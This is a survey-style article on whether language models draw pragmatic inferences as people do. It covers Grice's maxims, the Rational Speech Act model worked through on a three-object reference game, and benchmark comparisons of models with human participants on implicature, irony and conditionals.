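# Do language models reproduce human pragmatic reasoning? Evidence from prompting studies

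## Pragmatic inference, reference games and how language models answer

Pragmatics is the study of how context, background knowledge and the purpose of a conversation affect what people take a sentence to mean. Speakers routinely communicate more than the literal meaning of their words. For example, someone who hears "some of the guests have arrived" will usually conclude that others have not, although the sentence would still be literally true if all of them had. Linguists call this a pragmatic inference.

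Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People now talk to them in ordinary language, so researchers want to know whether the models pick up implied meanings, and they test this with the same tasks they give human participants. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed the datasets available for such tests and found that a model's handling of implied meaning and reference remains hard to evaluate. This is partly because a model can resemble people in one respect and not in another.

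### Grice's cooperative speaker

Most work in the field starts from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys without stating it. He called the unstated part an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the answer would be pointless if he believed it was shut, so the driver infers that it is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol.

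The driver can reason this way because he assumes that the passer-by is cooperating. Grice's Cooperative Principle is the expectation that each contribution will suit the accepted purpose of the conversation, and he divided it into four groups of maxims. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, though Grice had doubts about the "no more". Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. Relation is "Be relevant", and under Manner, speakers should be clear, brief and orderly. Grice saw talk as rational joint action and did not intend the maxims as etiquette. He compared conversation with two people mending a car, where a person who needs four screws expects the other to hand over four.

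On this account, a hearer must be able to work out an implicature by argument, even if in practice they grasp it instantly. The speaker has made a remark, and there is no reason to think they have stopped cooperating. But the remark would not be cooperative unless the speaker also believed some further thing. The speaker knows that the hearer can see this and has done nothing to prevent the conclusion, so the speaker means the further thing too.

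The word "some" is the standard example of pragmatic inference. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) explains the reasoning behind it with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". The speaker could have said "all", which would have been relevant and more informative, and would have done so if they knew that Alex had eaten all of them. Since the speaker knows how many Alex ate, the listener can conclude that Alex did not eat all of them. Linguists call this a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" belong to a scale of strength, and choosing the weaker word suggests that the stronger one does not apply.

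The inference from "some" to "not all" depends on the premise that the speaker knows whether all do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke. When Gina replies "Some athletes smoke", she conveys that she does not know about the rest, not that the rest don't smoke. A speaker can also withdraw the implicature without contradiction by adding "indeed, all do", which is good evidence that "not all" is not part of the meaning of "some".

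Critics of Grice object that his principles predict implicatures that people do not draw, and often fail to single out one implicature among several candidates. Experimenters face a more practical problem. Goodman and Frank (2016) point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that an informal theory like Grice's can predict only the direction of an effect, whereas experimental data are graded. If 64 per cent of participants choose one reading and 36 per cent the other, no one can determine from the maxims alone whether 64 per cent is the right figure.

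### A game with three objects

Researchers measure pragmatic inference with simplified conversations, such as reference games. In a reference game, a speaker and a listener both see a small set of objects. The speaker describes one of them, and the listener guesses which one. In a common version, the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say only one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

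Suppose the speaker has to describe the blue circle. "Circle" and "blue" are both true of it, but only "circle" picks it out, because "blue" also fits the blue square. Now suppose a listener hears "blue". A listener who thinks about the speaker will notice that the speaker could have said "circle" to pick out the circle, but had no equally clear word for the blue square, since "square" also fits the green square. That listener will lean towards the blue square. Researchers label the options in these two trials as follows.

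| Trial | Target (favoured by pragmatic reasoning) | Competitor (true, but not favoured) | Distractor (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker describes the blue circle | "circle" | "blue" | "square", "green" |
| Listener hears "blue" | blue square | blue circle | green square |

The listener's reasoning is a simple version of the inference from "some" to "not all". The speaker had a stronger word for one of the possibilities and did not use it, so that possibility becomes less likely. The game gives researchers more control because it lists the alternatives explicitly, whereas with an everyday sentence they have to guess which ones the hearer considered.

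### The Rational Speech Act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, expressed this reasoning mathematically. Their Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is still a common way to frame the problem. *PragReST* (2026), which presents a method for training language models in pragmatic reasoning, is based on the same idea that speakers and listeners reason about each other and about what else the speaker could have said.

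The model has three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who knows only what the words mean. Write *o* for an object, *u* for a word (an utterance), and true(*u*, *o*) for a function that equals 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it is false. Then

$$P_{L_0}(o \mid u) \propto \text{true}(u,o)\cdot P(o)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes the right-hand side for every object and divides each result by the total. P(*o*) is the prior, the probability that a speaker would refer to object *o*, before anything is said. In the simplest case, all three objects are equally likely.

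Above the literal listener sits a pragmatic speaker, S₁, who chooses words with that listener in mind:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(o \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]\big)$$

The logarithm measures how well the word leads a literal listener to the right object, and the cost term lets a modeller penalise long or awkward expressions. The parameter α is the speaker's rationality. At α = 0 the speaker picks among the true words at random, and as α grows the speaker chooses the best one more often. When all words have the same cost, as here, the formula reduces to the literal listener's probability raised to the power α.

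At the top is the pragmatic listener, L₁, who works backwards from the word to the object by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

$$P_{L_1}(o \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid o)\cdot P(o)$$

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, call this the Gricean listener, to set it apart from listeners who reason less deeply.

The textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* and *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) both build the model on the same three objects. The latter gives the results for α = 1 and a flat prior. A literal listener picks the blue circle with probability 1 after hearing "circle" and 1/2 after hearing "blue". A speaker who wants to convey the blue circle therefore gives "circle" a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of 1/2. Dividing each weight by their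 total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The same steps give the speaker's probabilities for the other objects.

| Object the speaker has in mind | "blue" | "circle" | "square" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the probabilities in the first column. A speaker would say "blue" with probability 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives 3/5 for the square and 2/5 for the circle, so the listener slightly prefers the target, the blue square. This preference grows as the speaker becomes more rational. At α = 2, a speaker with the blue circle in mind says "circle" with probability 4/5, and the listener who hears "blue" chooses the square with probability 5/7. At α = 4, these probabilities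 rise to roughly 0.94 and 0.89.

The cookie example works the same way. Degen supposes that there were four cookies and that, before the speaker says anything, Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. If Alex ate all four, a speaker with α = 1 says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. A literal listener who hears "some" assigns a probability of 0.25 to Alex having eaten all four, while a pragmatic listener assigns 0.0625. RSA therefore makes "not all" very likely but not certain, replacing Grice's all-or-nothing implicature with a matter of degree.

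RSA assigns distractors a probability of exactly zero, but participants sometimes choose them through inattention or a slip, so the model must be adjusted before it can be compared with data. Franke and colleagues make the common assumption that, with some small probability ε, a person guesses at random among the three kinds of option.

### How closely people follow it

Frank and Goodman tested their model on 745 people recruited online. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, each person completed one trial, dividing 100 points among the options as bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use. Another was given a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third was told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and Frank and Goodman used this group's bets as the prior, a measure of how much each object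 stood out. With α fixed at 1, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

Those near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence for pragmatic reasoning than they seem. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, re-examined the materials and found that in about a third of the items the word already singled out one object, so literal meaning was enough. In about 40 per cent, no reasoning could have identified the intended object. Only about 17 per cent had the structure of the "blue" example. Sikos and colleagues then ran three experiments and added a comparison that Frank and Goodman had left out, a literal listener who uses only word meaning and the prior. RSA fitted people's choices well, but no better than the literal listener did. People who played the speaker were informative,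 but people who played the listener rarely took that into account.

The prior explains much of this, as an earlier replication discussed by Sikos and colleagues shows. The objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, so the green circle was the target whether the listener heard "green" or "circle". It also stood out least. When the word was unknown, 12 per cent of choices went to the green circle, 30 per cent to the green square and 58 per cent to the blue circle. With those figures as the prior, the listener equation at α = 1 gives the target a probability of 0.375 after "green" and about 0.24 after "circle", down from 0.6. The actual listeners chose the target more often than the model predicted, 64 per cent of the time after "green" and 35 per cent after "circle", but after "circle" most still chose the blue circle.

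A language model that always picks the target matches Grice's ideal listener, but not the people in these experiments, who split their choices and sometimes preferred the other object.

### How a language model gives an answer

Given the text so far, a typical language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text the user supplies at the start is the prompt. For a reference game, the prompt might list the three objects and the four permitted words, explain the rules and end with a question about which word the speaker would use.

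The simplest way to get an answer is to let the model write one. But a single written answer hides how close the decision was, so many researchers read the probabilities themselves, a method known as direct probability scoring. Franke and colleagues start from the log-probability of each answer option *y*, given the prompt *x*, adding up the contributions of its tokens *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on:

$$S(y) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

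Suppose a model gives "circle" a probability of 0.30 and "blue" 0.10, with the rest spread over continuations that are not among the options. Rescaled to these two words alone, the probabilities are 75 per cent for "circle" and 25 per cent for "blue". Many benchmarks would record only "circle". This winner-takes-all rule discards the 25 per cent for "blue", which is part of the prediction if the aim is to predict how a group of people divides.

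Temperature is a setting that makes the sampling of tokens more or less random. The software divides the log-probabilities by the temperature before converting them back into probabilities. In the example, "circle" is three times as likely as "blue" at a temperature of 1, nine times as likely at 0.5, and only about 1.7 times as likely at 2. Near zero, the model always answers "circle". Franke and colleagues write the inverse of temperature as α because it has the same position in their formula as the rationality parameter has in the formula for the RSA speaker. The similarity is only mathematical, since α in RSA scales a quantity that describes what a listener would understand, while in a language model it scales the log-probabilities produced by training, and the formula has no term for a listener.

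The prompt can also change what the model does. In-context learning is a model's use of instructions and examples in its prompt, without retraining. OpenAI researchers popularized the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, with one-shot prompts, which add one worked example, and few-shot prompts, which typically add 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of question answering in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with zero-shot prompts, 84.0 with one-shot prompts and 85.0 with few-shot prompts.

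Researchers still explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt in different ways. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several explanations, including Bayesian inference and gradient descent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the ability more loosely as a form of pattern completion, which suggests a problem for reference games. If the prompt contains a dozen solved rounds, a model might do well by continuing a pattern in the solutions, such as "choose the object that shares a feature with both of the others", without reasoning about the speaker. A zero-shot prompt avoids that shortcut, but the result then depends more on how the instruction is worded.

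Some of these methods don't work on newer systems. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before they answer, and their developers often restrict access to the settings described above. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page notes that the available parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a GPT-5 series error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. In another thread, *GPT-5 models*, a request for a temperature of 0.2 fails because the model accepts only the default of 1. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings without warning. An experimenter could therefore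 wrongly believe that the temperature was zero.

The remaining option with such models is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. A hundred runs measure a true rate of 60 per cent only to within about ten percentage points either way, which is barely enough to distinguish the RSA listener's 3/5 from 50 per cent.

### Six senses of "human-like"

Experimenters call one concrete question, with its particular word and three particular objects, an item. A condition is a group of items of the same kind, such as all the trials in which a listener hears an ambiguous word. Given this distinction, the claim that a language model interprets language as people do can mean any of the following.

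- The model picks the same meaning as most people, for instance "not all" when it reads "some".
- Its answers match people's average choices over a whole condition, such as a 60–40 split between target and competitor.
- Its answers match people's choices on each item, so that the questions that divide people also divide the model's probabilities.
- Its inferences grow stronger or weaker when people's do, as when the speaker turns out not to know all the facts.
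- It arrives at its answers as people are thought to, by considering what else the speaker could have said.
- Its answers vary in the way that people differ from one another, with some simulated participants (model runs that stand in for individual people) staying literal throughout and others reasoning about the speaker.

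## Whether models pick the meaning people pick

A language model is human-like in the least demanding sense if it chooses the interpretation that most people choose. To test this, experimenters give people and models the same short scenarios with the same answer options, and count how often each picks the intended reading. In a slightly stricter test, they also check whether models have trouble with the same kinds of questions as people and choose the same kinds of wrong answers.

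In most studies, the researchers write an answer key and score both people and models against it, rather than treating the most common human answer as correct. The key usually matches the majority's answer, but it allows only one right answer per question, even when people are almost evenly split.

### From near chance to near-human scores

Early results were poor. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges with an indirect answer to a yes/no question. For example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies "I have to work", meaning no. The researchers wrote each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once "which means yes", and counted a model as right if it gave the sensible version the higher probability. Human annotators agreed with the answer key 86.2 per cent of the time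 on average, and the best of them 92 per cent. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, scored 57.7 per cent, against 50 for guessing.

GPT-4 did much better, scoring 81.8 per cent. It reached 86.5 per cent, the human average, when the prompt included five worked examples with the reasoning spelled out. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference between models mainly to fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after it has learnt to predict text. Developers had fine-tuned the best models on tasks where every example had its own instruction. Companies publish little about this training, so the explanation is hard to check, but Cohere offered two versions of a 52-billion-parameter model that differed only in fine-tuning. With five solved examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned version scored 75.4 per cent and the other 65.1. With no examples, they scored only 60.2 and 58.5. The examples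 probably helped by showing the fine-tuned model what form the answer should take, since its accuracy did not fall when the researchers gave the examples random labels.

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses multiple-choice questions to show what kind of mistake a model makes, which a yes/no test can't do. Most of the wrong options represent a particular misunderstanding. In one question, Nate is heading for the door when his wife asks, "Are you going out?" and gestures towards a full garbage bag. The right answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out. The literal option is that she wants to know his plans, and the other two merely pick up on words or associations, such as that she wants him to bring friends over. The questions cover polite lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour,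 coherence between sentences, and remarks that openly break one of Grice's maxims.

The researchers compared seven models with 374 people. The smallest models did no better than chance, while the largest came close to human accuracy on some tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the most human-like errors. When people missed the intended meaning, they usually chose the literal option and rarely an unrelated one. The model did the same, but it chose the literal option more often than people did. It was weaker on irony, broken maxims and humour, and picked the right punchline only 55 per cent of the time.

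Two further experiments give conflicting evidence on whether models use the story as people do. When Hu and colleagues removed the story and left only the remark, accuracy fell most on irony for both people and models, which suggests that they were using the story in similar ways. But when the researchers shuffled the words of the story, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. They may have been reacting to individual words, such as a mention of someone's anger, without following what happened. The researchers expected people to struggle with the shuffled stories but did not test this.

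Newer models have closed most of the gap on the same questions. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on the questions from both earlier studies, in English and in a Mandarin Chinese adaptation. In English, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 100 per cent on humour, 97 on irony and 98 on broken maxims. On the yes/no exchanges it scored 86 per cent, about the same as the average person in the earlier study, though the format and selection of exchanges differed. Small models still score poorly. Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta, chose the right punchline 23 per cent of the time, when guessing among the five options would give 20.

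Some of this improvement may not be real. Both sets of questions had been online for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### Harder dialogue and different mistakes

Cao and colleagues also wrote new questions from television comedies, 60 in English from *The Big Bang Theory* and 60 in Chinese from *My Own Swordsman*. They condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names to make the source harder to recognise. Only this part of their benchmark has a human baseline. Ten native speakers of each language answered every question. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key.

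| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 85 | 79 | 66.5 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Average of eight models | 42 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 52 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 35 | 45 | 17 | 42 | 28 |

Every model did worse on these dialogues than on the short written stories, and most did worse than people. Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the human average on everything except Chinese maxims. Its lead on humour is hard to interpret, because the right answer was the punchline from the original script, and people chose it only two-thirds of the time. Choosing it more often does not mean that the model judges humour as people do. Gemini may also have recognised some of the dialogue, since the researchers kept most of the original wording.

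A model can seem to match people in one language and fall well short in another. Across all the tasks, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 93.5 per cent in English and 92.9 in Chinese, and Llama-3.2-3B came last with 51.1 and 36.3. The models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English, while the other four averaged 66 per cent in English and 56 in Chinese.

The models' wrong answers were less human-like than one would expect from the best scores. On the comedy dialogues, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's, for every phenomenon and in both languages. The biggest difference was in Chinese irony, where 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal, against 15 per cent of people's, but people made only 20 errors on that task, three of them literal. The figures for models also come mostly from the weaker ones. On the English dialogues,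 Gemini made only 24 of the eight models' 726 errors, too few to show whether a strong model goes wrong in the way people do.

Stronger models sometimes make the opposite mistake and read too much into a remark. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests questions whose meaning depends on the situation. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" can be a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host sitting beside an open one. In another scenario, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the models' typical error was to choose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself". The models seem to have treated the word "confidently" as a sign of contempt, while people were reluctant to assume bad intentions without clearer evidence.

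Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, examined whether people and models have trouble with the same expressions. The study had 36 questions, each with two possible interpretations, and the final analysis included 20 people. They gave the intended answer 92.1 per cent of the time overall, though this figure seems to include three easy attention checks that everyone in the analysis had passed. Without them it is about 91.4 per cent. People did best on sarcasm (99.2 per cent) and worst on roundabout descriptions of causes (79.2 per cent), such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims". Under Grice's maxim of Manner, speakers should be clear and brief, so saying this instead of "killed" can suggest that something about the event was unusual.

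Kang asked two chat models to choose an interpretation in words. GPT-4o-mini gave the intended answer 86.1 per cent of the time and Gemini-flash-1.5 80.6 per cent. Like people, they did better on questions with a literal answer than on questions with an implied one, though for people the difference was small and not statistically significant. Gemini-flash-1.5 got every literal question right but only two-thirds of the implied ones. Both models had perfect scores on numbers and on "some". They did worst on sentences such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", whereas people did worst on causes. The intended answer is that Carolyn did not paint the board, but Kang accepts that a reader could reasonably conclude only that she may not have. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable interpretations that differ from the intended answer.

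The study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these two models and people. That is weak evidence that they are equally accurate, because the study had only six questions of each type, so a single answer changes a model's score on that type by 17 percentage points.

Kang also tested two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two interpretations. The models scored only 44.4 and 55.6 per cent, and Kang concluded that this method does not capture human-like interpretation. But Kang used it only on the older models and asked only the chat models to answer in words, so the gap in scores could come from the method, the models or both. The prompt for the chat models also explained the difference between literal and implied meaning, which could have helped them.

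The two older models' results on the sentences about ability show another weakness of accuracy scores. Both models did better than people when the implied reading was right, but got every question wrong when the literal reading was right. They favoured the implied reading regardless of the sentence, which looked like pragmatic skill on half of the questions.

### Two kinds of "if"

A much larger study found similarly rigid behaviour in newer models. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They used two kinds of sentence that look alike but lead people to different conclusions.

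One example is "If you mow the lawn, I will give you fifty dollars." In classical logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so the promise is broken only if you mow the lawn and don't get the fifty dollars. You could still get the money for another reason, such as cooking dinner. But people usually understand the sentence to mean that you will get the money only if you mow the lawn. One explanation is that the speaker would have mentioned other ways to earn the money if there were any, which is similar to the reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all".

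The other is "If you are hungry, there is pizza in the oven." People usually conclude that the pizza is there whether or not you are hungry, because hunger doesn't affect what is in an oven. The speaker mentions hunger only to explain why the pizza might interest you. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after J. L. Austin's example about biscuits on a sideboard.

In the critical questions, the "if" part was false. Participants read that the lawn had not been mowed and that Mary had earlier said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€." They then judged whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. The expected answer was no. In the matching question with a biscuit conditional, John was not hungry, and Mary said that if he was hungry, there was pizza in the oven. Participants were expected to answer that there was pizza. Logic alone doesn't settle either question.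 In the control questions, the "if" part was true and the context also gave the answer, so participants didn't need to infer it.

People gave the expected answer to more than 88 per cent of the lawn-type questions but only 57 per cent of the pizza-type ones. The models did as well as people on the control questions but much worse on the critical ones. Most of the models fell into one of two groups.

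- Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the logical meaning and usually drew neither inference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11 per cent of the lawn-type questions and 3 per cent of the pizza-type ones.
- Eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4 Fast, read every "if" as "only if". This gave the expected answer about the lawn and the wrong one about the pizza. Llama 3.3 scored 97 per cent on the lawn-type questions and 17 per cent on the pizza-type ones.

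Among the other five models, Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to everything, so it did better on pizza than on lawns, the reverse of the human pattern.

Average accuracy ranged from zero for the small model DistilBERT to 83.3 per cent for Llama 3.3. The top score must include the control questions, since Llama 3.3 averaged 57 per cent on the critical ones. Morosi and colleagues found no significant difference between open and closed models, between the two main types of architecture, or between reasoning models and others. Results were very similar across the four languages. The researchers concluded that models handle the literal meaning of conditionals well but do not adjust it to context as people do.

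The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for the "only if" group than for the logical group. The answer that there is no pizza because John isn't hungry clearly misreads the sentence. But the answer that Mary's remark does not tell us whether Paul got the money is defensible, especially since the question asks what is true "based on what Mary says". The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but report only true and false for the models, so it is unclear how they treated model answers that chose neither. They collected the models' answers in October and November 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

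### What a high score leaves out

A model can choose the right meaning without working it out from what the speaker said. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* by hiding the remark. In one example, from a recorded conversation, a speaker says "Some places nail them for tax", implying that not all places do. Both people and Gemma 3 27B recognised every implicature of this kind. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 100 per cent when they saw neither the remark nor its context and only had to judge whether the implied statement was true. A statement that not all places do something is usually true, so a perfect score on these questions is very weak evidence that a model understood "some".

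The same study found a larger gap on implicatures from natural dialogue, where people scored 78 per cent and the best model 60 per cent. Even GPT-5.4 did worse than chance. However, the models chose between true and false, while people rated how likely the implied statement was on a seven-point scale. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted people as right if their ratings for that statement were, on average, higher than their usual ratings, but people can rate a statement higher than usual without thinking it is true.

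Even when a model draws the inference, scoring it against an answer key can hide how much people disagree. On the pizza question, the answer in the key is yes, so a model that always says yes scores 100 per cent, but 43 per cent of people's answers were something else. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their answers are "correct" only in a normative sense, and that their analysis leaves out the wide variation between individuals. Ruis and colleagues likewise found that some of the human errors in their data came from exchanges with more than one reasonable interpretation. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it." The answer in the key is yes, there is a bus, but someone could reasonably take the reply as a no.

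Researchers often remove ambiguous examples from their tests. Ruis and colleagues kept theirs because they wanted to compare how people and models handle ambiguous language, and they criticised an earlier implicature test in the BIG-bench collection for discarding such examples. Arai and Ren kept a question only if at least four of five annotators chose the same answer, which almost guarantees a human score of 80 per cent or more. They then built a harder set of 400 questions, partly by choosing ones where models and annotators disagreed. On that set, people scored 88 per cent, OpenAI's o3 scored 67 and GPT-5 scored 62. This selection makes the gap look larger than it would be on a typical sample. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent.

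A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that 57 per cent of people say yes to a question and the rest say no. Two people chosen at random will give the same answer with probability

$$0.57^2 + 0.43^2 \approx 0.51$$

If 57 per cent of people answer yes, a model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen person 57 per cent of the time. That is more often than another person would, because the model always gives the majority answer. This also happens when people are less divided. If 86 per cent choose one of two answers, two people agree about 76 per cent of the time, but a model that always gives the more common answer matches a person 86 per cent of the time.

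A model can be good at choosing the answers marked correct in the answer key, so a score above the human average does not make it more human-like. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than people on most of the comedy dialogues. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a system built on GPT-4o, which appeared to be more accurate than people on one set of implicature questions.

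One remedy is to treat the model as one more rater in the group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which deals with models that grade other models' work, compares how well the model agrees with individual human raters and how well those raters agree with each other. It reports questions with high, partial and low human agreement separately, because a single overall score hides the differences between them. Some evidence from outside pragmatics suggests that models and people find the same cases difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models that labelled texts disagreed with people mostly on the texts that also divided people, and they disagreed more with one another on those texts too.

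## How the wording of a prompt and the scoring of answers change the result

Kang compared older and newer models, but the gap in scores could have come from the models or from the way Kang tested them. To find out which, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions in several ways. When they do, the scores often vary widely.

### One inference in several formats

Someone who hears "The movie is good" may conclude that it is not excellent, just as "some" suggests "not all". Researchers can look for this inference in the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, or they can ask the model for a judgement about the sentences, which is called metalinguistic prompting.

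| Format | What the model reads | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability scoring | "The movie is good" | The probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence |
| Single judgement | A question about whether one of these sentences follows from "The movie is good", then the same question about the other | The probability of "Yes" in each case |
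| Comparison | A question about which of the two sentences, numbered 1 and 2, follows | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |
| Rating | One sentence at a time, with a five-point scale | The average rating of each sentence |
| Free answer | An open question | A person reads the reply and classifies it |

Direct scoring with raw probabilities favours short and common sentences. Suppose that after "The movie is good", a model gives "The movie is excellent" a probability of 0.002 and "The movie is not excellent" 0.00005. The first sentence is 40 times as probable, but the second has an extra word, and every extra word lowers the total probability. A length correction averages the log-probability over the words, which gives typical probabilities per word of about 0.21 and 0.14. The first sentence still scores higher, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

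A base-rate correction measures how much the context changes the probability of each answer. Suppose a model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.001 without context and 0.002 after "The movie is good", while "not excellent" rises from 0.00001 to 0.00005. "Excellent" is still more probable, but the context only doubled its probability and multiplied that of "not excellent" by five. The corrected score therefore favors "not excellent", which is the pragmatic reading.

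Scoring the labels "1" and "2" instead of the sentences avoids the problem of length, but a model may favour one number whatever stands beside it. The remedy is to ask twice, with the sentences in both orders. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, average the two results. If *A* is the prompt that lists "not excellent" first and *B* the prompt that lists it second, the model's preference for "not excellent" is

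$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(1\mid A)}{P(2\mid A)} + \log\frac{P(2\mid B)}{P(1\mid B)}\right]$$

A model that gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2 in both orders has a preference of zero. With prompt *A* alone, the model would have seemed to draw the inference every time.

### The case for reading probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that prompted answers can understate what a model's probabilities contain. In one of their examples, a researcher can directly check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Answering the question well requires the model to report the result of applying the grammatical pattern, so a model that has learnt the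 pattern could still fail.

Hu and Levy tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging the grammar of single sentences, and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. Scoring answers directly from the models' probabilities nearly always worked as well as prompting or better. Prompted models did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one. Their answers agreed less with the probabilities the further the question was from predicting the next word.

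Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested. They related this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. They suggested that a language model's competence corresponds to the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance to its answers to prompts. They did not test pragmatic inference, and they gave the models no worked examples.

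Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, made a similar argument by comparing models with young children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. If prompting masks knowledge in the same way, the effect should be largest in the weakest models. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between direct and prompted scores shrank as models grew, for both word prediction and grammar, but the grammar result only just reached statistical significance and two model families hardly changed.

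### Sixty word scales

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) applied Hu and Levy's comparison to implicature. The study uses scalar diversity, the fact that some words suggest "not the stronger one" much more reliably than others. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but are much less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". A human-like model should therefore draw the inference often for some pairs of words and seldom for others.

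Cho took 60 such pairs from an earlier experiment with people and had GPT-4o write 100 short sentences for each, such as "The movie is good" for "good" and "excellent". This produced 6,000 sets of sentences. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters). All six models are small and old by 2026 standards.

Cho tested each model with direct scoring and three prompts. The simple prompt asked whether one sentence follows from the other. The second first told the model that it was a helpful writing assistant, and the third presented the sentence to be judged before asking the question. Cho used each prompt for single judgements and for comparisons, and counted an answer as accurate if the model preferred the pragmatic reading.

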